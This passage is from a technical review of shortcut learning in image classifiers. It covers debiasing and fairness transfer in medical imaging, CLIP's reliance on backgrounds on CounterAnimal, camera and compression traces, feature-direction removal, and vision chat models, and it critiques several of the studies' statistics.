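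Larger gains appeared only in a test without images. Zhang and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from patient records and added a false clue, a noisy copy of the outcome that matched the real one 90% of the time on average in training but only 10% in the test. ERM's AUC fell from about 0.88 without the clue to 0.305 with it. The best method reached 0.400, which is still worse than guessing. When the clue was right only half the time in training, ERM scored 0.865 and the best method 0.872.

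Model selection mattered more than the training method. When Zhang and colleagues chose the settings on records from another group of hospitals, where the clue was right half the time, ERM's AUC rose from 0.305 to 0.678, and the best method reached 0.733. A hospital that can obtain even a small labelled sample in which the suspected shortcut fails may therefore gain more from using that sample to select a model than from changing the training method.

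Zhang and colleagues suggest that real shortcuts are subtler and more numerous than a single false clue, and that a few hospitals may not differ enough from one another to reveal them.

### Fair at home, unfair elsewhere

Yang and colleagues studied age, sex and race as shortcuts. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from Boston, using four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. The methods were ERM, resampling, Group DRO, a moving average of the network's parameters, and two adversarial methods, DANN and CDANN. In DANN, a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, while the first is trained to produce features that make this prediction fail. CDANN does the same within each diagnosis.

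The fairness gap is the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom the network misses. With ERM, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points. For an enlarged heart, it was about 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80. Group DRO and DANN could nearly close that gap, with a similar AUC, on new images from Boston, where the training data came from.

Networks with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC on the five outside collections, although OODSelect found large sets of X-rays on which such a trend reverses. Fairness carried over much less reliably. Across 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap outside ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, by age, to −0.50 for a collapsed lung, by sex and race. It was negative in five combinations and weakly positive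 in three. The results for race come from the only outside collection that records it. An earlier workshop paper, *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift*, also found that fairness gains often disappeared at five external hospitals.

To see how this can happen, let $E$ be the share of ill patients missed, with subscripts for women and men. The gap at a new site is then

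$$E^{\text{new}}_w-E^{\text{new}}_m=\underbrace{E^{\text{home}}_w-E^{\text{home}}_m}_{\text{gap at home}}+\underbrace{\big(E^{\text{new}}_w-E^{\text{home}}_w\big)-\big(E^{\text{new}}_m-E^{\text{home}}_m\big)}_{\text{unequal effect of the shift}}.$$

Debiasing a classifier at the hospital where it was trained reduces only the part of the gap between groups that was already present there. Yang and colleagues give the example of an ERM network trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding. At Stanford, the rates at which it wrongly cleared ill women and ill men differed by 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points.

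The formula shows where the problem lies but not what causes it. One possible cause is that a network achieves equal error rates by correcting for the patient's group. Suppose the scores of ill patients have a standard deviation of 1, and their average lies 1 above the decision threshold for men but only 0.5 above it for women, perhaps because of how one hospital positions its patients. The network misses 16% of ill men and 31% of ill women. If it learns to recognise women and add 0.5 to their scores, it misses 16% of each group. At a hospital where the original difference does not exist, the corrected network misses 7% of ill women and 16% of ill men, whereas an uncorrected one would miss 16% of both.

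### Which selection rule carried over best

This example suggests choosing networks that cannot recognise the group at all, and the selection results of Yang and colleagues suggest the same. They discarded networks with a poor AUC in Boston and compared eight rules that use only Boston data to choose among the rest. For each of 42 combinations of outside collection, task and patient grouping, they measured how much the chosen network's fairness gap exceeded that of the fairest available network.

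Choosing the network whose features contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Yang and colleagues measured this information by training a simple classifier to predict the group from each network's frozen features. Among the training methods, DANN, which deliberately removes this information, had the smallest average gap at other hospitals.

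The evidence for this ranking is weaker than Yang and colleagues' p-value of about $10^{-93}$ suggests. A rank test on 42 results per rule cannot produce a value that small, even if one rule wins every comparison. They evidently treated 1,000 random resamplings of the same 42 results as separate observations. Those results also come from only five collections and overlapping sets of networks. The higher-ranked rule is a reasonable default for a developer with no outside data, but it needs confirmation at other sites.

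Debiasing also has drawbacks. Among networks that detected X-rays without abnormal findings, those with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration, so a predicted risk of 20% was more accurate for some groups than for others. Age or sex can also be a cause of disease, as sex is for breast cancer. In such cases, a network that ignores it discards valid evidence.

### Rulers and dark corners in skin photographs

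*Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest contrast between a constructed test and outside data. Bissoto and colleagues trained networks to distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions in images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. These images contain seven kinds of artefact, including rulers, hair, ink marks and dark corners. The researchers divided one collection so that several artefacts were correlated with opposite diagnoses in training and testing. In the most extreme version, the correlation between rulers and melanoma was 0.35 in the training images and −0.34 in the test images.

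To reduce bias, they sorted the training images into more than 90 groups by diagnosis and combination of artefacts, then applied Group DRO. They also altered the test images with NoiseCrop, which enlarges the lesion and replaces the surrounding skin with random noise.

| Training | AUC, original test images | AUC, NoiseCrop test images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.58 | Just over 0.72 |
| Group DRO | 0.68 | 0.74 |

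Group DRO raised the AUC by 0.10 on the original images but by only about 0.02 after NoiseCrop removed the background. The ERM network had evidently learned useful features of the lesion, but the artefacts outweighed them in its predictions. Similarly, networks trained on Waterbirds could recognise birds against a plain grey background.

Bissoto and colleagues then tested the same networks on four outside collections of 200 to 872 images. Group DRO alone helped on PH2, whose images have dark corners like those in the training data. It helped on ordinary photographs from the Derm7pt collection only when the training set was strongly biased, and it did not help on Derm7pt's dermatoscope images. Adding NoiseCrop gave a consistent advantage only on PAD-UFES-20, which has ink marks, and lowered performance on the other three. The researchers count three successes out of four by taking whichever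 version of the method did better on each collection, but a developer would have to choose one version in advance.

The two kinds of test disagree partly because they change the artefacts in different ways. In the earlier example of a classifier that gives object and background equal weight, ignoring the background gains 34 points when the cue reverses but only 8 when it becomes useless. The constructed test reverses the artefacts, which is the case where debiasing helps most. In the outside collections, some artefacts are rare or absent, so a network that relies on rulers, for example, loses little if the images contain none.

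The outside images also differ in ways that the training groups did not cover. Two of the collections contain ordinary photographs instead of dermatoscope images, and Derm7pt's rulers have a different style. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that their networks learned to ignore the listed artefacts but did not learn to rely on medically meaningful features. They also suspect that removing the background exposed how much the networks depended on other weak cues in it. The noise may have confused the networks on unfamiliar images, although it did not do so on the original collection.

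### Separating disease from sex

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested methods that try to keep the shortcut out of the features used for diagnosis. Most of these methods split a network's features into two parts. The first part, $z_1$, predicts the disease and the second, $z_2$, predicts the cue. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2),$$

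where $D$ is meant to measure how strongly the two parts depend on each other. The methods differ in their choice of $D$. Distance correlation compares the distances between images in $z_1$ with those in $z_2$, and is zero only if the two are independent. MINE trains an extra network to estimate how much information they share. A third measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the distributions of $z_1$ and $z_2$.

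One medical task was detecting fluid around the lungs in X-rays from Stanford, with the patient's sex as the cue. The other was detecting drusen, small deposits under the retina, with an artificial image filter as the cue. The cue matched the diagnosis in 95% of training images. The table shows AUCs on balanced and reversed test sets, and how accurately a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from $z_1$ (guessing would give 50%). The adversarial method, which works like DANN, uses a single set of features.

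| Method | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, reversed | Sex recovered | Retina, balanced | Retina, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
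| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.94 | 0.82 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing by oversampling the rare combinations accounted for almost all of the improvement. The best disentanglement methods removed much more information about sex than rebalancing did, but their AUC on the reversed test was 0.01 higher, well within the variation between runs. On the retinal images, disentanglement did improve on rebalancing, though the results of rebalancing alone varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

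Distance correlation probably needs rebalancing because its penalty otherwise conflicts with the labels. If sex matches the diagnosis in 95% of training images, even features that capture each one perfectly will be strongly related, and the penalty discourages them. This conflict does not always prevent good results, since MINE did well without rebalancing. However, MINE took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

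A more basic flaw of MMD is that the penalty, as Müller and Berens define it, is small whenever $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same distribution, even if they are dependent. Two identical copies would have a small penalty despite sharing all their information. That may explain why MMD left so much information about sex in the disease features.

The test images come from the same collections as the training images, so the study does not show how the methods would perform at another hospital. The difference between rebalancing and MINE might matter more there. If Yang and colleagues are right that fairness transfers better when features contain less demographic information, MINE's features should have an advantage that a test at Stanford cannot show.

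### Better data as an alternative

Changing the training data may help more than changing the loss function. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that classifiers lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) on external data, and that training on several centres improved generalisation. Zech and colleagues' network trained on both hospitals also had the highest AUC in Indiana, 0.815 compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the networks trained on one hospital. This difference is uncertain because there were few pneumonia cases, and their other experiment suggests that pooling data can do harm if the disease is much more common at one hospital.

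Checking a collection before training can expose some of these problems. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether image sharpness or contrast alone predicts COVID-19. Both predicted it in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Passing such a check rules out only the cues it tests. One of the three, BIMCV, comes from the project that supplied the infected patients for DeGrave and colleagues' second pair of collections. Combining those patients with uninfected patients from PadChest created new differences between the classes.

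A hospital with enough labelled images can also train its own classifier. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, training on PadChest beat every method for generalising from the American hospitals. But a local classifier can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A classifier that relied on this difference could become less accurate when the hospital replaced a scanner.

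## Do large pretrained models still rely on shortcuts?

It is hard to say which test images are OOD for CLIP, because OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web and never released the collection. Users therefore can't check what CLIP was trained on, as a hospital could with a classifier it trained itself. The training data may even include sketches.

CLIP also classifies differently from the networks discussed so far. One encoder turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi_I(x)$, and another turns a text $t$ into a list $\phi_T(t)$ of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the text is the image's own caption. To classify images, a user writes a prompt $t_c$ for each class, such as "a photo of a gull", and picks the class whose prompt is most similar to the image:

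$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\,\cos\big(\phi_I(x),\phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled training images for the task.

### When the training data is the web

A model tested zero-shot on Waterbirds never sees the training set, so the 95% correlation between birds and backgrounds in that set cannot affect it. Any reliance on the background must come from the web data used in pretraining. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP therefore had the same shortcut that the Waterbirds training set was designed to induce.

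Overlap between the pretraining data and the test set is a separate problem. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports retraining CLIP on a collection of 200 million images after removing those most similar to each test set, so that the rest were about as dissimilar to the test images as ImageNet is. CLIP lost 11.1% of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and 6.0% on ImageNet-R. Near-copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of its performance, although many other sketches remained in the collection.

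*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) instead separates images by style, dividing natural photographs from renditions such as drawings. Its filter kept about 1 million of ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training images as natural. Some of the rejected images may be ordinary photographs, but even a network trained only on ImageNet may have seen renditions.

For web-trained models, a rare combination of common subjects and backgrounds may be a better test than a new style. For example, the web has many images of polar bears and of grass, but few of polar bears on grass.

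### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, used this idea to build CounterAnimal. They collected recent photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled each background by hand. They then ran one version of CLIP on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an easy set and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a hard set. The dataset covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

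The version of CLIP used for the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. Across all the animals, its accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy set to 37.0% on the hard set. Part of this 30-point drop comes from the selection, since picking a model's best and worst backgrounds produces a gap even if they differ only by chance. Other versions of CLIP are a fairer test, and all of those with reasonable accuracy also did worse on the hard set. The accuracy of ViT-L/14, a larger model from OpenAI, fell from 85.4% to 70.3%.

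Wang and colleagues also checked whether the easy backgrounds were more common on the web. They searched LAION-5B, a public collection of web images, and counted the backgrounds in the top 100 results for each animal. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their table, but many counts were very small.

Networks trained on ImageNet had smaller drops than CLIP models of similar design, although CLIP had looked much more robust in earlier comparisons. To find out why, Wang and colleagues built a second set, CounterAnimal-I, by the same procedure but used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the backgrounds. The table gives the drop from easy to hard in points, and the CLIP models are OpenAI's versions.

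| Network | CounterAnimal, CLIP | CounterAnimal, ImageNet | CounterAnimal-I, CLIP | CounterAnimal-I, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 18.4 |

CLIP models and ImageNet-trained models each look worse on the test set built from their own family's mistakes, so neither set can show which family is more robust in general. Many ImageNet-based tests favour CLIP in the same way. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. CLIP has different weaknesses, and its data contains its own shortcuts, such as the watermarked images of cartons in LAION.

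Learning from captions does not by itself prevent shortcuts. Wang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear model, CLIP's training objective leads the model to associate captions with backgrounds when the two are strongly correlated and the background signal is strong. They also compared this objective with ordinary training on coloured digits. Colour predicted the label better than shape did in training, but the relationship between colour and label was reversed in testing. Both methods did badly, reaching 16.4% accuracy with CLIP's objective and 17.1% with ordinary training.

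### How much of the drop comes from the background?

A polar bear photographed on grass may also be further away, or in an odder pose, than one photographed on snow. To test how much the background matters, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, 2025) cut out the animal, replaced everything else with grey and enlarged the result. CLIP's accuracy drop on CounterAnimal shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained without the background. The other 6.5 points may not all be due to the background, because enlarging the animals also removed differences in their size.

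Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less to backgrounds. They divided each image into regions, blocked CLIP's access to one region at a time, and measured how much the similarity to the predicted class fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the most influential regions lay mainly outside the animal. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore occurred on 2.0% of all easy images and 3.4% of all hard ones, which would explain about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates.

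This is probably an underestimate. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, where the background may change the prediction even if the animal itself has more influence. For example, ptarmigans and prairie chickens look alike, but ptarmigans usually appear on snow and prairie chickens on grass. The cut-out experiment would count such an error as a background effect, but the region method probably would not. Together, the two results suggest that backgrounds matter on CounterAnimal but do not account for most of the drop.

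Agarwal and colleagues then used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 backgrounds each. Newer encoders classified more of these images correctly, mostly because they made fewer errors unrelated to the background. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was right on 52.2% of the images, and a comparable model from Google's newer SigLIP 2 family, at higher resolution, was right on 64.1%. The background caused 15.6% of the first model's errors and 19.8% of the second's, which is about 7% of all images for each model.

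### Larger models or better data?

On CounterAnimal, larger CLIP models had smaller accuracy drops, but more training data made little difference. For a ViT-B/16, increasing the training set from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Filtering the data helped more. A ViT-L/14 lost 16.0 points when trained on 2 billion LAION images and 9.4 when trained on the filtered DataComp-1B dataset.

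Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, reached a different conclusion about size. They tested 194 public models zero-shot on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.68 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA but only 0.27 on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object can mislead the model. The next table shows how the results correlate with parameter count and training set size. The lower two rows are from a repeat of the CelebA and UrbanCars tests using the 80 prompt templates standard for ImageNet.

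| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Parameters, 80 templates | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Training images, 80 templates | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Model size predicts UrbanCars accuracy less well than it predicts ImageNet accuracy. But the near-zero correlation between size and UrbanCars accuracy depends on the prompts. With different prompts the correlation is 0.19, which is weak but statistically significant for 194 models.

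Prompts matter because a zero-shot classifier has no training stage to set the boundary between classes. Suppose that when both cues mislead, the scores for urban cars and for country cars each have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0.5 on the correct side of the boundary. Accuracy is then 69% for both groups. If the wording of the prompts moves the boundary by 0.5, accuracy rises to 84% for one group and falls to 50% for the other. Worst-group accuracy drops by 19 points, even though the model relies on each cue as much as before.

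Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Across 26 pairs, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied by model family. The pairs come from 11 series of models, five of them from SigLIP and SigLIP 2. In all five, the largest model did worse than the smallest, by 5 to 32 points. In the other six series, the largest model did better in four, the same in one, and 46 points worse in one.

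Accuracy can also change erratically with size within a single series of models. Three CLIP models of increasing size, all trained on 2 billion LAION images, scored 72.8%, 48.8% and 78.4% on the worst group of UrbanCars. UrbanCars has only 125 images per group, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points. On the hard set of CounterAnimal, models with the same designs and training data improved steadily, from 66.3% to 73.1% and 77.0%, so whether size helps depends on the test.

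The evidence on data needs similar care. The smallest training set in the study has 13 million images, and models trained on it scored 3.8% on ImageNet. These models fail at nearly everything, so including them strengthens any correlation between performance and the amount of data. On UrbanCars, models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, scored 25 points higher than models trained on an uncurated one of similar size, and Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to curation alone. But DFNDR-2B comes from a project that also changed the models' design and training. DataComp-1B and its unfiltered counterpart, CommonPool-1B, offer a closer comparison. Models trained on each averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although those trained on the filtered data scored 28 points higher on CelebA.

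### Traces of the camera

Images with balanced backgrounds can still contain cues that people cannot see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and file compression leave in an image's pixels. These traces can correlate with the image's content because people photograph different things in different ways. In LAION, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

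To test whether networks learn such correlations, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet with 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one combination to each class. They varied the share of images that followed their class's assignment and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. They then classified test images by their nearest neighbours in the network's features, in two ways. First, images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one. Then they reversed this. If $A_{\text{same}}$ and $A_{\text{diff}}$ are the two accuracies, the effect of compression is

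$$\Delta=|A_{\text{same}}-A_{\text{diff}}|.$$

$\Delta$, which would be 0 for a network unaffected by compression, grew with the strength of the artificial correlation. The features also came to carry more information about resizing and camera make, although nobody had manipulated either.

In a second experiment, Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned LAION images in which the correlation between camera settings and topics was weak, natural or strong. CLIP-style networks trained on the strongly correlated set were the most easily distracted by the type of camera. Since only the selection of images differed, this is good evidence that the correlation causes the sensitivity.

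It is less clear how much sensitivity to these traces lowers accuracy in practice. ImageNet's natural correlation between compression and class is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and weak artificial correlations did not noticeably lower accuracy on ordinary images. Training with colour changes, blur and greyscale made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to the traces and raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 26.4% to 30.0%. But greyscale images resemble sketches more than colour photographs do, so the gain may not come from the reduced sensitivity.

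Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer to already trained encoders and trained it to hide the images' JPEG settings. The layer also made the encoders less sensitive to other traces of image processing, perhaps because compression and resizing leave similar marks. This is the opposite of the Whac-A-Mole pattern, in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on others. Accuracy on shifted ImageNet sets rose for many encoders, especially the most sensitive ones, but sometimes fell for DINOv2, which was trained without labels or captions and was already less sensitive.

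### Removing a cue from the features

Adding a layer is one way to correct an encoder without retraining it. Another, which P-ClArC also uses, is to subtract the direction $v$ in its features that represents a cue:

$$\bar h=h-(v^\top h)\,v,$$

where $h$ is the list of features for an image and $v$ has length 1. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, compared 16 ways of finding $v$ for DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP. They measured collateral damage, the accuracy lost on images that do not contain the cue, and steering disparity, the share of the accuracy lost to a cue that is still missing after its removal. Both should be zero.

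The simplest choice for $v$ is the difference between the average features of images with and without the cue. On CelebA, where the task was to classify sex and the cues were 39 other attributes, this choice lowered DINOv2's accuracy on images without the cue by 15.3 points. Another choice is the direction that best separates the two sets of images, found with a linear support vector machine (SVM). It reduced accuracy by 0.02 points.

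The order reversed when the aim was to undo a watermark, with the difference of averages doing better than the SVM. On pictures of cats with the word "husky" over them, the difference of averages recovered 89% of SigLIP's lost accuracy (a steering disparity of 0.11), and the SVM recovered 61% (a disparity of 0.39).

A small example suggests why. Suppose a watermark adds 1 to each of two features, and the second feature also varies widely because it carries information about the object. An SVM trained to detect watermarks will rely mostly on the first feature, which is less noisy. Subtracting the SVM's direction removes little information about the object but leaves the watermark's effect on the second feature. The difference between the average features of images with and without the watermark points along both features, so subtracting it removes the watermark completely, along with some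 information about the object.

Almost nothing worked for noise and blur. The difference of averages recovered 4% of the accuracy lost to one kind of noise, and the SVM reduced accuracy slightly further. Noise and blur may destroy information that subtraction can't restore. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested only ten classes in the watermark and corruption experiments, but their results show that detecting a cue accurately doesn't guarantee that it can be removed.

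### Where pretraining helps

Pretrained models have advantages on some standard tests. The best all-round model in the study by Sarridis and colleagues, a SigLIP encoder, reached 89.2% worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars without training on either. This matches CHORD's 89.1% on CelebA and beats many debiasing methods trained on UrbanCars. Choosing the best of 194 models inflates its scores somewhat, but a nearly identical SigLIP encoder also scored high, at 88.3% and 81.6%.

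*From What to How* (2025) also reports that spurious visual cues affect CLIP less than they affect linear classifiers, and affect larger versions of CLIP even less. CLIP did much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with text in the image. These weaknesses come from its use of language, so a test of backgrounds would not detect them.

When balanced labelled images are available, retraining a model's last layer can work better than using a larger encoder. Rubinstein and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 91.8% for a ResNet-50 whose last layer was retrained with DFR, and 83.6% for a much larger CLIP model used zero-shot. Masking the background raised CLIP's score to 96.0% when the true label helped choose which part of the image to keep, and to 86.8% without the label. But retraining the last layer was not enough on UrbanCars.

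The data used to train the new last layer matters as much as the encoder. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which covers 89 models, found that CLIP's effective robustness fell significantly after it was given a last layer trained on ImageNet. Such a layer can learn ImageNet's own correlations. But effective robustness can also fall because accuracy on typical images rises, so the result does not prove that the new layer made CLIP worse at classifying atypical images.

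*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses a harsher test, in which every training image of an animal has the same kind of background, such as snow for ptarmigans and grass for prairie chickens. The test images include the reverse pairings. Because the training images never show either animal on the other's background, any success on the reverse pairings must come from what the encoder learned during pretraining.

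### Chat models that answer questions about images

Chat models combine an image encoder with a language model, so they may inherit the encoder's shortcuts. Wang and colleagues tested two chat models on CounterAnimal, giving them the same 20 possible answers for each image as the CLIP model in the table had.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Share of easy accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
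| MiniGPT-4 | 48.0% | 39.7% | 8.3 | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.1% | 30.1% | 10.0 | 25% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 86.4% | 72.1% | 14.3 | 17% |

The chat models lost fewer points than CLIP, but they were also less accurate on the easy images. Relative to its accuracy on those images, MiniGPT-4 lost about as much as CLIP, and LLaVA-1.5 lost more. The chat models' low scores on common backgrounds suggest that they had trouble naming the species at all, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the background.

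Chat models look much better on the background images of ImageNet-D, a set of difficult synthetic pictures. Rubinstein and colleagues list scores of 73.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and 17.6% for CLIP. But they took the LLaVA-1.5 score from earlier work, and the two scores are comparable only if both models chose from the same answer options. Both chat models tested on CounterAnimal date from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.
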